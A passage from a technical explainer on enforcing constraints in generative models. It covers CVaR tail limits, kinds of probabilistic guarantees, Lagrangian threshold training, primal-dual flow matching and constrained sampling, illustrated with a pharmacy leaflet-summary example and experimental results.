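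The reverse is not true, as the rambling summaries show. A tail constraint can also allow some violations. If 0.1% of summaries are five words over the limit and the rest are one word under, the worst 1% have an average cost of −0.4. This satisfies the constraint because the compliant summaries in that 1% offset the violations. Setting the cost of every compliant output to zero would prevent this offsetting, but a CVaR of zero would then require that no output violate the limit.

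CVaR adds little for a yes-or-no property. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a pass as 0, and the failure rate $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, then CVaR is $p/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, limiting CVaR to 0.2 therefore limits the failure rate to 0.2%. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a study of robot motion planning, also finds that limiting the CVaR of a yes-or-no violation amounts to setting a tighter limit on its probability.

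CVaR is also hard to estimate because it depends on outputs that a test may miss. A test of 100 summaries from the rambling model has a $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%, chance of containing no rambling summary, in which case the estimated CVaR would be −1. According to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), meeting the tail constraint may no longer guarantee the violation rate when CVaR is computed from a sample.

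The mean and CVaR are both weighted averages of the costs, sorted from best to worst. The mean weights all costs equally, whereas CVaR puts all the weight on the worst fraction. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use this to criticise Safe RLHF, a method that fine-tunes language models while limiting the mean of a learned harm cost. They want the new model to have a lower cost than a reference model at every rank, including the median and the 99th percentile. Such a model would also have a lower mean and a lower CVaR for every $\varepsilon$.

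The constraint that Chittepu and colleagues use in training is weaker. It adds up the improvements over all ranks, counting ranks that get worse as zero, and requires the total to reach a threshold. A model could therefore meet it by greatly improving its typical answers while its worst answers became worse. In their experiments, their method did produce more harmless answers than Safe RLHF, including on a separate test set.

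### A sampler that avoids bad tails

Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, steer a diffusion model away from its worst outputs without retraining it. Their method can weigh average cost against CVaR, but their main experiments use CVaR alone. With $q$ as the original model's distribution, they look for the distribution $p$ that minimises

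$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $\beta$ is again the price of moving away from the original model, and the divergence covers whole sampling paths. Since CVaR is itself a minimum over a threshold $\eta$, they can fix $\eta$ first. The problem then becomes ordinary KL-penalised sampling with the cost $\max(C-\eta,0)/\varepsilon$. The exact solution multiplies the original probability of each output by

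$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(C-\eta,0)}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)$$

and rescales. Outputs that cost less than $\eta$ keep their relative probabilities, and costlier ones become rarer. It remains to choose a single number, the $\eta$ that minimises

$$G(\eta)=\eta-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(C-\eta,0)}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)\right].$$

The curve $G$ can have several dips, so a search may end in the wrong one. Liang and Yu add a quadratic term $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(\eta-\eta_c)^2$, centred on a chosen value $\eta_c$, which leaves a single dip if $\kappa$ is large enough. They then use ternary search, which evaluates the curve one third and two thirds of the way along the current interval, discards the outer third next to the higher value, and repeats. After 20 rounds the interval is about 3,300 times shorter. The search draws one batch of samples from the original model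 and reuses it for every evaluation.

The sampler also needs a value function, which predicts from an unfinished sample how costly the finished output is likely to be. Liang and Yu prove a finite-sample bound that covers errors in both the threshold and the value function. They assume that costs lie in a known range from $l$ to $u$, and that the curve with its quadratic term is strongly convex, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. They also assume that a linear combination of fixed features can represent the quantity behind the value function exactly, and that the sampler draws exactly from the reweighted denoising steps. With CVaR alone in the objective, the total variation distance from the intended distribution is then, with high probability, at most

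$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{2\beta}\,e^{(u-l)/(\beta\varepsilon)}\,\delta_V+\frac{\delta_\eta}{4\beta\varepsilon},$$

where $T$ is the number of denoising steps, $\delta_V$ is the error in the value function and $\delta_\eta$ is the error in the threshold. Both errors shrink as the number of samples grows. The bound concerns closeness to the distribution that the method aims for. It doesn't guarantee that CVaR falls below any particular limit, because the method makes CVaR small without setting a limit for it.

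The exponential factor can also make the bound useless. In one image experiment, the cost is file size, with $T=50$, $\beta=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$. The original model's images average about 96, and the worst fifth average about 123, so the range $u-l$ is at least 27. The factor in front of $\delta_V$ is then more than $10^{11}$. Unless the value function is almost perfect, the bound is above 1, and any two distributions satisfy it.

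The theorem does not cover the image runs. They used Stable Diffusion v1.5 with neural networks as value functions and no quadratic term, and the main sampler chose one of only 20 candidates at each step. Liang and Yu generated 512 images per random seed and averaged the results over five seeds. The results for the prompt "cat" are below.

| Measure | Sampler | Average | Average of worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
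| File size (lower is better) | Original model | 95.99 | 123.38 |
| | Candidates, average cost | 73.03 | 89.67 |
| | Candidates, CVaR | 67.14 | 78.41 |
| | Particles, average cost | 60.00 | 74.57 |
| | Particles, CVaR | 64.53 | 73.59 |
| Aesthetic score (higher is better) | Original model | 5.885 | 5.460 |
| | Candidates, average cost | 5.917 | 5.515 |
| | Candidates, CVaR | 5.929 | 5.534 |

Aiming the candidate sampler at CVaR instead of the average reduced the file size of the worst fifth of images by about 13% and also improved the average. The gains were larger for the prompts "dog" and "rabbit". Improvements in aesthetic score were tiny. The particle sampler keeps a population of 32 unfinished images and repeatedly copies the promising ones. Aiming it at CVaR raised the average file size by 4.5 and lowered the worst fifth's by only 1.0, about one standard error. Switching from the candidate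 sampler to the particle sampler, while still aiming at the average, improved the worst images more than switching the candidate sampler to CVaR.

The comparison at equal $\beta$ also favours the CVaR sampler, because dividing by $\varepsilon=0.2$ makes it push five times as hard against costs above the threshold, which may explain part of its advantage. Liang and Yu addressed this on synthetic data by trying four values of $\beta$, and the CVaR sampler produced fewer high-cost samples each time. For images they used only one value per measure. They also caution that a small file isn't necessarily a good image, since less detailed images compress better.

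### What a percentage counts

Whichever constraint a developer chooses, a figure such as 99% may be a percentage of the outputs for one input, of inputs, or of repetitions of the whole test. A developer can estimate $P(x)$, the satisfaction rate for a single leaflet $x$, by generating many summaries of that leaflet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for unwanted behaviour and found that many queries produce it with a nonzero probability below 1%.

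An average guarantee and a per-input guarantee of 99% are

$$\mathbb{E}_x[P(x)]\ge 0.99\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(x)\ge 0.99\ \text{ for every } x .$$

The average guarantee allows total failure on 1% of inputs, just as an overall rate can hide a failing group, because $0.99\times 1+0.01\times 0=0.99$. A pharmacy could meet it if every leaflet led to a wrong dose in one summary out of 100, or if one leaflet in 100 led to a wrong dose every time. When the errors are spread evenly, a second summary of the same leaflet will usually reveal an error by disagreeing with the faulty one. But if they all fall on one leaflet, every patient who takes that medicine gets a wrong dose, and a second summary will also be wrong.

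Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a medical example of the same gap in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's predicted ranges for patients' outcomes could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. The paper explains that no useful method can guarantee 95% for every individual patient without assumptions about the data, because the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average. A method can guarantee 95% for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients by guaranteeing 99.5% overall, but the paper proves that essentially no method can do better than this crude solution.

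A pharmacy is in a better position than the doctor because it can run the model on the same leaflet as often as it likes. If it uses a fixed list of leaflets, it can estimate $P(x)$ for each one. But it still can't rule out a rate of zero for leaflets it hasn't tested without assuming something about how they resemble the tested ones.

The third use of a percentage is the confidence level. Before a test, the pharmacy doesn't know which leaflets and summaries it will happen to draw, and an unlucky sample can make a poor model look good. A confidence level of 95% means that the procedure would give a correct bound in at least 95% of repetitions on fresh samples. It isn't the share of summaries that are correct. All three percentages can appear in one guarantee:

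$$\Pr_{\text{test}}\Big[\Pr_x\big(P(x)\ge 0.999\big)\ge 0.99\Big]\ge 0.95 .$$

The conclusion here is that, for at least 99% of leaflets, at least 99.9% of summaries pass. The procedure used to reach it errs in at most 5% of repetitions. When the conclusion is correct, the overall satisfaction rate is at least $0.99\times 0.999$, or 98.9%.

Some guarantees average over test samples and inputs together. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a sample of checked examples to set a cutoff, usually gives such guarantees. A 99% guarantee could then hold even if one sample in 100 led to a cutoff that always fails. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the standard guarantee doesn't rule out an unusual sample after which nearly all future predictions are wrong. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), which applies the method to factual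 claims in generated text, acknowledges both kinds of averaging and warns that results for one user or subject may differ significantly from the target.

In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) let the cutoff depend on features of the prompt, because a single cutoff tends to succeed too rarely on hard prompts and more often than necessary on easy ones. A version of their method also guarantees, with a chosen probability over the checked sample, that the cutoff reaches the target rate over prompts, so it again keeps the two percentages separate. They count a set of answers as a success if it contains at least one correct answer, which is not enough for a pharmacy that hands each patient a single summary.

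### How small rates add up

A violation rate that looks negligible for one output may not be negligible over many. If each output violates a property with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ outputs is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p=0.001$, the probability of at least one failure is about 10% for 100 outputs, 63% for 1,000, and more than 99.99% for 10,000. Jones and colleagues use the same calculation with a separate probability for each query, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. They stress that developers usually test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models answer billions a day.

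Without independence, the union bound still limits this chance to $np$, the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues give this inequality for the steps of a robot's run, where one step affects the next. The chance can be much lower than $np$ if the violations cluster. Suppose the pharmacy picks one leaflet at random and summarises it 1,000 times. If every leaflet has a violation rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. If instead one leaflet in 1,000 has summaries that always violate the property and the others never do, the chance is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 summaries violate the property when it happens. The expected number of violations is one in both cases.

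If a pharmacy chain hands out 10,000 summaries and errors are independent, it needs a violation rate of about one per million summaries to have a 99% chance that none contains a wrong dose.

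## Training a model to meet a threshold on each property

Once a developer has set a threshold for each property, training can search for the reward weights that meet them all.

### The closest model that meets the thresholds

Khalafi and colleagues look for the model that stays as close as possible to the original while each average reward reaches its threshold. With $q$ as the original distribution, $r_i$ as the reward for property $i$ and $b_i$ as its threshold, the problem is

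$$\min_p\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{p}[r_i]\ge b_i\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,m .$$

For a pass-or-fail reward, $b_i$ is a required satisfaction rate.

The standard approach turns the thresholds into costs. Each one gets a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$, which is the cost per unit of shortfall. Adding these costs to the divergence gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(p,\lambda)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)+\sum_i\lambda_i\big(b_i-\mathbb{E}_p[r_i]\big).$$

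Suppose for now that the multipliers are fixed. The divergence is an average of $\log(p/q)$ over outputs from $p$, so the reward terms can go inside the same average, and the Lagrangian becomes

$$L(p,\lambda)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\lambda)+\sum_i\lambda_i b_i-\log Z(\lambda),\qquad q_\lambda(y)=\frac{q(y)\,e^{\sum_i\lambda_i r_i(y)}}{Z(\lambda)},$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p=q_\lambda$. The best model for these multipliers is therefore the original distribution, reweighted by the exponential of a weighted sum of rewards. This is the exact solution of KL-penalised fine-tuning again, with $\lambda_i$ in place of $w_i/\beta$.

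It remains to choose the multipliers. With $p=q_\lambda$, the Lagrangian is

$$g(\lambda)=\sum_i\lambda_i b_i-\log Z(\lambda),$$

which is known as the dual function. A model that meets every threshold has no positive shortfall, so its Lagrangian is at most its divergence from $q$. Hence $g(\lambda)$ never exceeds the smallest divergence that such a model can have. Khalafi and colleagues prove that the largest value of $g$ equals this smallest divergence, and that the multipliers that attain it make $q_\lambda$ the solution. They assume that some model exceeds every threshold.

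Suppose 60% of the pharmacy model's summaries are in plain language, and the pharmacy requires 90%. The odds have to rise from 1.5 to 9, a factor of 6. A reward of 1 for a pass multiplies the odds by $e^{\lambda}$, so the multiplier is $\ln 6$, or about 1.79. The divergence from the original model is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.23 .$$

The dual function gives the same number. Here $Z=0.6\times 6+0.4=4$, and $0.9\ln 6-\ln 4\approx 0.23$. (The paper prints the dual function without the term $\sum_i\lambda_i b_i$. That would give −1.39 here, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so the omission is presumably a slip.)

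The multiplier also measures how fast the divergence grows as the threshold rises. Near 90%, each extra percentage point adds about 0.018 to the divergence. A rate of 100% would bring the divergence to only 0.51, but no finite multiplier achieves this rate, because $q_\lambda$ assigns some probability to every output that the original model could produce.

Raising one rate can lower another. Suppose 75% of all summaries are free of invented claims, but only two thirds of those in plain language are. The table compares the original model with the exact solutions for a 90% threshold on plain language alone and for 90% thresholds on both properties.

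| | Original model | Threshold on plain language | Thresholds on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and free of invented claims | 40% | 60% | 80.3% |
| Plain, with invented claims | 20% | 30% | 9.7% |
| Not plain, free of invented claims | 35% | 8.75% | 9.7% |
| Neither | 5% | 1.25% | 0.3% |
| All plain summaries | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| All summaries free of invented claims | 75% | 68.75% | 90% |
| KL divergence from original | 0 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

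With a threshold on plain language alone, the share of summaries free of invented claims drops by about 6 points. Adding the second threshold prevents this. The multiplier for invented claims becomes 1.42, and the multiplier for plain language rises from 1.79 to 1.98 because the reward for avoiding invented claims favours summaries that aren't plain. If the pharmacy had required only 65% of summaries to be free of invented claims, the model in the middle column would already meet that threshold, and the second multiplier would be zero.

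### Finding the multipliers

In this example we can solve for the multipliers because we know how often each combination of properties occurs. In practice, training has to search for them. The slope of the dual function is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial\lambda_i}=b_i-\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[r_i],$$

which is the shortfall on property $i$. To climb towards the maximum, training moves each multiplier in proportion to its shortfall and never lets it go below zero:

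$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i+\eta\,(b_i-\mathbb{E}_{p}[r_i])\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $p$ is the current model. A multiplier rises when its reward is below the threshold and falls when the reward is above it. Each round of training first improves the model for the current multipliers, then estimates the average rewards from new outputs and updates the multipliers.

In the 60% example, suppose $\eta=10$ and each round finds the exact solution for its multiplier. The multiplier starts at 0. The shortfall of 0.3 raises it to 3, which overshoots and gives a pass rate of 96.8%. The multiplier then falls to 2.32, 1.94 and 1.81, while the pass rate falls to 93.9%, 91.2% and 90.2%.

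Khalafi and colleagues print the update with the opposite sign, as $\lambda+\eta\,(r-b)$, which contradicts their Lagrangian. With that sign, the multiplier in this example would stay at zero and the rate would stay at 60%. The error is probably only in the text, since their fine-tuned image models did move towards the thresholds.

The estimated rewards are noisy. If each round uses 100 summaries, the estimate of a 90% rate has a standard error of 3 points. With $\eta=10$, this randomly shifts the multiplier by about 0.3, which moves the exact solution's rate to about 87% or 92%. A smaller step or a larger batch reduces the noise, but a smaller step requires more rounds and a larger batch requires more computation per round.

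Training also doesn't find the exact solution for each multiplier. A network can represent only some distributions, and the Lagrangian isn't convex in the network's weights, so training may stop at a poor solution. For diffusion models, Khalafi and colleagues extend their duality result by assuming that the network can produce any distribution over sampling paths. They call this assumption mild because such networks are usually very large, but no finite network satisfies it exactly. They also leave open how fast the alternating updates converge and how many samples the updates require.

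### When the thresholds can't all be met

The theory assumes that some model meets all the thresholds. For pass-or-fail properties, such a model exists if the original model has any chance of producing an output with every required property. If that chance is $a$, keeping only those outputs gives a model with a rate of 100% on every property and a divergence of $-\ln a$ from the original. Even if just one summary in 1,000 passes all four of the pharmacy's checks, this divergence is only 6.9, so in principle the pharmacy can set every threshold as high as 100%.

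Some properties exclude each other. Suppose the pharmacy wants every warning from a leaflet in the summary, but the warnings alone exceed the length limit. No summary of that leaflet can have both properties. If half of the original model's summaries contain all the warnings, the other half meet the limit, and both thresholds are 60%, then both shortfalls are 10 points and each round raises both multipliers by $0.1\eta$. The reweighting favours both halves equally, so the model never changes. With both multipliers equal to $\lambda$, the dual function is $0.6\lambda+0.6\lambda-\lambda=0.2\lambda$, which grows without bound.

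With thresholds of 70% for the warnings and 50% for the length, the rates settle at 60% and 40%, each 10 percentage points below its threshold. The model stops changing only when the two multipliers rise at the same speed, which requires equal shortfalls. The procedure therefore splits the shortfall equally, although the pharmacy may care far more about the warnings.

A multiplier that keeps rising while its shortfall persists is a warning sign, but this also happens when training is slow or the network can't represent a model that would comply. The developer can't identify the cause from the multipliers alone. For instance, it is unclear why the contrast score fell so far short with PickScore in the image experiments with a threshold of 1.0 on both regularisers.

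One remedy is to cap each multiplier at some value $c_i$. This is equivalent to relaxing each threshold from $b_i$ to $b_i-s_i$ and adding a penalty $c_i s_i$ to the objective, with $s_i\ge 0$. The Lagrangian then contains the term $(c_i-\lambda_i)s_i$, which has a finite minimum only if $\lambda_i\le c_i$. Setting a higher cap for the warnings than for the length limit would relax the length limit first. The caps are weights that the developer must again choose, but they affect the result only where meeting the thresholds would require a multiplier above its cap.

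A developer can also describe a property by examples instead of a reward. Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, use this approach to make an image model represent minority groups better, or to adapt it to new data without losing its earlier abilities. For each additional data distribution $q_i$, they set an upper limit on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i\,\|\,p)$. They also reverse the order in the main objective, which becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $q$ is the original data distribution. The solution is then a mixture,

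$$p=\frac{q+\sum_i\lambda_i q_i}{1+\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

so a higher multiplier means that a larger share of outputs resembles that group of examples. If the data sets don't overlap, a limit of $b_i$ requires a share of at least $e^{-b_i}$. A limit of 0.69 therefore requires half of all outputs. Two data sets with limits of 0.5 each would need 61% each, so no model could meet both limits.

### Learning from a yes-or-no checker

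The rewards in the image experiments are differentiable, so training can calculate how to change an image to raise its score. A yes-or-no checker doesn't provide this information, because a tiny change to an output almost never changes the verdict. Huan and colleagues developed Primal-Dual Flow Matching to train flow-matching models with such a checker. "Primal" refers to the model and "dual" to the multiplier.

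Let $a$ be the share of training data that pass the checker, and let $b$ be the required rate. When $a<b$, the distribution that fits the data best while reaching the required rate multiplies the probability density of every passing output by $b/a$ and that of every failing output by $(1-b)/(1-a)$. With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.9$, the factors are 1.5 and 0.25. Their ratio is 6, so this is the same reweighting as in the pharmacy example, even though Huan and colleagues measure the divergence in the opposite order. The multiplier is different:

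$$\lambda^{*}=\frac{1-a}{1-b}-\frac{a}{b}\approx 3.33 .$$

It grows without limit as $b$ approaches 1.

In ordinary flow matching, training picks random noise $x_0$ and a training example $x_1$, and forms an unfinished sample $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t x_1$ at a random time $t$ between 0 and 1. The network $v$ learns to predict the direction $x_1-x_0$ from $x_t$ and $t$. Huan and colleagues add the shortfall to this objective:

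$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2+\lambda\,(b-P),$$

where $P$ is the model's satisfaction rate. To find out how a change in the network would affect $P$, they train a second network that predicts success. The procedure is as follows.

1. Train the model by ordinary flow matching.
2. Generate samples from random noise and have the checker label each finished sample.
3. Train the predictor to give the final verdict from an unfinished sample and its time. The sampler is deterministic, so every point on a path leads to the same finished sample and gets the same label.
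4. Update the model to fit the data and, with weight $\lambda$, to move unfinished samples in directions that raise the predicted chance of success.
5. Measure the satisfaction rate on fresh samples, add $\eta\,(b-P)$ to the multiplier, and return to the second step.

The predictor is a smooth function, so training can calculate the directions in the fourth step. It doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, but it needs examples of both success and failure. If the first model almost never passes, the predictor has too few successes to learn from. The method also needs training data that at least come close to satisfying the constraint. Otherwise, fitting the data and satisfying the constraint require conflicting changes to the network.

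### What the theorem guarantees

Huan and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds grows, the satisfaction rate is eventually at least $b-E$, up to a difference that shrinks to zero. The error term is

$$E=e_{\max}\left(1+\frac{2}{k\,\big((1-a)^{1/3}+a^{1/3}\big)^3}\right),$$

where $k$ is the smallest curvature of the dual function over the range of multipliers. The number $e_{\max}$ is the largest value over that range of

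$$e(\lambda)=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon+\mu\,(A_1\nu+A_2\nu^2)}{2(\mu-\lambda)}} .$$

This bounds the total variation distance between the trained model and the exact solution for a given multiplier. Here $\nu$ measures the network's error in predicting directions, $\varepsilon$ measures the gap between the trained network's performance and the best it could achieve, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ depend on how smooth the directions are. The values of $a$ and $\lambda$ determine $\mu$.

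The main assumptions are these:

- Some of the training data pass, but a smaller share than the target, and the target is below 100%.
- The directions are smooth, and the network can predict them with an error of at most $\nu$ for every multiplier that training uses.
- The multiplier never exceeds a fixed cap.
- For every multiplier up to the cap, training ends within $\varepsilon$ of the best value that the network can reach.
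- The multiplier steps shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.
- Each multiplier update uses the exact satisfaction rate. If it uses an unbiased estimate instead, the guarantee applies only to the expected rate.

Nobody can compute $E$ for a real network. The error $\nu$ is the difference between the network's directions and the true directions for the ideal distribution, which are unknown outside simple examples. The constants $A_1$ and $A_2$ depend on worst-case smoothness, and $\varepsilon$ depends on the best possible network, which training may not produce. Huan and colleagues assume that all these quantities are finite but don't measure them.

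The rest of the formula can be computed, and it shows how small the errors would have to be. If $a=0.6$, $b=0.9$ and the cap is 3.33, the lowest value the theorem allows here, then $k$ is about 0.025 and $E$ is about 22 times $e_{\max}$. To guarantee a rate of 89%, $e_{\max}$ must be below 0.0005. Even if training is perfect ($\varepsilon=0$), the quantity $A_1\nu+A_2\nu^2$ must be below about $7\times10^{-8}$. This quantity bounds the KL divergence of the exact solution from the best network's distribution, so the best network would have to match the exact solution almost perfectly. With 96% of the data passing and a target of 99.5%, the factor of 22 becomes about 1,370.

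The theorem shows that the shortfall disappears as the network and its training improve. It can't guarantee that a particular model meets the thresholds, so the evidence that the method works on real networks comes from experiments.

### What the experiments found

Huan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary flow matching and, in most tasks, with FM-RE, an earlier method that also needs only a yes-or-no checker. FM-RE gives the checker's result a fixed weight, while their method uses a multiplier that changes with the shortfall.

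| Task | Data that pass | Target | Ordinary flow matching | FM-RE | Primal-Dual Flow Matching | Test samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 96% | 99.5% | 96.37% | – | 99.51% | 100 × 50,000 |
| Ball, 8 dimensions | 100% | 99.923% | 97.633% | 99.923% | 99.906% | 100 × 10,000 |
| Ball, 20 dimensions | 100% | 99.748% | 90.918% | 99.748% | 99.755% | 100 × 10,000 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, exact data | 100% | 98% | 14.19% | 43.17% | 97.74% | 10 × 2,000 |
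| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, degraded data | 39.47% | 90% | 9.82% | 46.33% | 90.48% | 10 × 2,000 |
| Fingerprints | 67.84% | 99% | 72.74% | 88.14% | 99.28% | 10 × 1,000 |
| Molecules | 95.2% | 60% | 32.77% | – | 48.75% | 10 × 1,000 |

The new method reached the target in four tasks, narrowly missed it in two and clearly missed it for molecules. The theorem's condition that the data pass less often than the target holds only for the two squares, the degraded data and the fingerprints, and the method reached its target in all three. The repeated tests appear to use new batches of samples from the same trained model, so they don't show how much the pass rate would vary between training runs.

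The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is a standard model of chaos in space and time, used for flame fronts among other things. A numerical solver produced the training data, and each example was a grid of 64 positions by 64 moments. To check a generated grid, Huan and colleagues took the state at each moment, ran the solver forward one step and compared the result with the next state in the grid. A grid passed if the average absolute difference was below 0.033. The difference was zero for all the training data.

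Even so, only 14.19% of the grids from ordinary flow matching passed. The network had learned an approximation of the data, and small errors were enough to violate the constraint. The average difference was 0.0409, about a quarter above the limit, so many grids probably failed narrowly, and a slightly looser limit could have raised the pass rate considerably. Primal-Dual Flow Matching lowered the average to 0.0235 and raised the pass rate to 97.74%. This is 0.26 percentage points below the target, or about one and a half standard errors, so the test doesn't settle whether the true rate reaches 98%.

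A model could pass the solver's check by producing only a few easy patterns, so Huan and colleagues also compared the statistics of generated and real grids. They made one histogram of how the rate of change in time varies with the slope in space, and another of how the curvature varies with the slope. The new method's average error was slightly higher than ordinary flow matching's on the first histogram (0.0107 versus 0.0087) and lower on the second (0.0269 versus 0.0453). By these measures, the new method raised the pass rate with little or no loss of realism.

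For the degraded data, they imitated a coarse sensor by replacing every ninth position in space with a value interpolated from its neighbours. The average difference in the training data was then 0.0555. They loosened the limit to 0.05, which 39.47% of the training grids met. With the new method, 90.48% of the generated grids met the limit, and the average difference was 0.0406. The generated grids followed the equation more closely than the training data did because the solver's checks gave the model information that the data lacked.

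A simpler remedy is to discard the failing examples and train on the rest. With the degraded data, filtering removed about 60% of the examples and raised the pass rate of ordinary flow matching from 9.82% to 33.24%, far below the 90% target. Both histogram errors, measured against clean data, also increased. With the two squares, where the noise had pushed only 4% of the points outside, filtering raised the pass rate from 96.37% to 98.74%, still short of the 99.5% target.

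Lack of data can't fully explain these failures, because ordinary flow matching still failed 86% of the time on the exact Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data, which needed no filtering. Filtering ensures that the examples have the property, but the training loss penalizes an error that breaks the constraint the same as any other error of its size. The new method runs the checker on the model's own outputs, so training can correct the errors that break the constraint.

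Multipliers have a practical advantage over FM-RE, which requires someone to search for a good fixed weight. With the weight used in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky tasks, FM-RE's samples passed less than half the time, though a different weight might have done better. For the ball tasks, where a sample passes if it lies within distance 1 of the origin, Huan and colleagues set their target to the rate that FM-RE had reached. Their method came within 0.02 points of that rate both times and matched the data distribution more closely than FM-RE did. It was also faster, taking about 25 minutes per round on the exact Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data, compared with 70 for FM-RE. Samples from three methods that use the ball's known shape passed 100% of the time in both tasks, so a developer who can describe the constraint exactly has better tools than a yes-or-no checker.

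In the fingerprint task, the checker reduced the ridges in each image to thin lines and passed the image if they formed fewer than 50 separate pieces. The new method had an average pass rate of 99.28%, with a standard deviation of 1.33 points between batches. Random sampling alone would give about 0.27 points for batches of 1,000. Since no batch can exceed 100%, a spread that wide means at least one batch had a pass rate of only about 97%, unless the printed figure is wrong. The average also exceeds the 99% target by less than its standard error, so the test doesn't establish that the model meets the target.

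For molecules, the property was chemical stability, meaning that every atom forms a permissible number of bonds. The new method raised the share of stable molecules from 32.77% to 48.75%, short of the 60% target, and slightly improved the fit to the training data. The target was compatible with that data, since 95.2% of the training molecules were stable. Huan and colleagues attribute the miss to their generic network, and they note that methods designed for molecules achieve higher stability. The multiplier rule can only put more pressure on the network while a shortfall remains, which was not enough to reach the target here.

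These experiments each constrained a single property. An engineer who needs simulated fields to obey an equation and also stay within a temperature range could use one checker that passes only fields with both properties. The threshold would then apply to the share of fields that pass, but fewer would pass at the start, which makes the predictor harder to train. Alternatively, each property could have its own predictor and multiplier, as the Lagrangian allows. Huan and colleagues tested neither option.

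## Enforcing a constraint during sampling

Huan and colleagues trained their model with a rising multiplier, but more than half of the molecules it generated were still unstable. An engineer can also enforce a constraint during sampling, without changing the trained network. The sampler can discard outputs that violate the constraint, block choices that would violate it, move a sample onto the set of permitted outputs, or keep the sample inside a region that shrinks to that set.

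These methods can change more than the pass rate. A natural standard of comparison is the model's own distribution conditioned on validity,

$$p(y)=\frac{q(y)\,\mathbf{1}[\,y\text{ passes}\,]}{\rho},$$

where $q$ is the original model and $\rho$ is its satisfaction rate. Invalid outputs disappear and valid ones keep their relative probabilities. No other distribution without invalid outputs has a smaller KL divergence from $q$.

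### Drawing again until the checker accepts

Rejection sampling draws an output, runs the checker, and draws again if the output fails. It needs only a pass or fail result, so it works with any model and any checker, and the outputs it returns follow exactly the model's distribution conditioned on passing. If draws are independent and each passes with probability $\rho$, the expected number of draws is $1/\rho$, and the chance that $n$ draws all fail is $(1-\rho)^n$.

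Suppose 60% of the summaries of a leaflet pass all the pharmacy's checks. The pharmacy then needs 1.67 drafts on average to get one that passes. It can't let the program run forever, so it allows five drafts. All five fail with probability $0.4^5\approx 0.0102$, which leaves about 1% of requests unanswered. The guarantee becomes "valid or no answer", and the pharmacy needs a fallback, such as handing out the official leaflet. If the program returned the fifth draft regardless, about 1% of patients would get a summary that had failed the checks.

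This calculation assumes every leaflet has a 60% pass rate. If 60% of leaflets always passed and 40% never did, the overall rate would be the same, but 40% of requests would go unanswered however many tries the pharmacy allowed, and those would be for the medicines that are hardest to summarise.

Rejection sampling needs many draws when valid outputs are rare. If one summary in 1,000 passes, the pharmacy needs 1,000 draws on average, and 4,603 for a 99% chance of getting one that passes. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the number of draws has no guaranteed limit. Each draw from a diffusion model requires running all the denoising steps, so Guo and colleagues train a correction instead.

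### Blocking tokens

A program can enforce a constraint on a language model's text as the model generates each token. In grammar-constrained decoding, described in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), the constraint is a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines the valid strings, such as the rules of a programming language or a data format. A parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The sampler sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the rest and draws the next token. This requires the model's probabilities at every step, which OpenAI's service did not provide at the time.

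Every finished string obeys the grammar, but a string that hits a length limit may stop before it is complete. The pharmacy could use a grammar that makes every summary open with a dose sentence in a fixed form, with the number from the reference entry. The opening dose would then always be correct. A wrong dose could still appear later if the grammar left the rest of the text free, and no practical grammar could rule out invented claims.

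The mask checks whether a valid ending is possible, but not how probable it is. Suppose the first token is A with probability 90% and B with probability 10%. The model goes on to a valid ending 1% of the time after A and always after B. Both tokens can lead to valid strings, so the mask allows both, and the masked sampler returns a string that starts with A 90% of the time. In the original model, valid strings that start with A have a total probability of $0.9\times 0.01=0.009$, and those that start with B have 0.1. The conditional distribution therefore gives

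$$\Pr(\text{A}\mid\text{valid})=\frac{0.009}{0.009+0.1}\approx 8.3\%.$$

Masking makes A about 11 times as common as it should be. It also moves the model further from the original than validity requires, with a KL divergence of 4.14 instead of 2.22.

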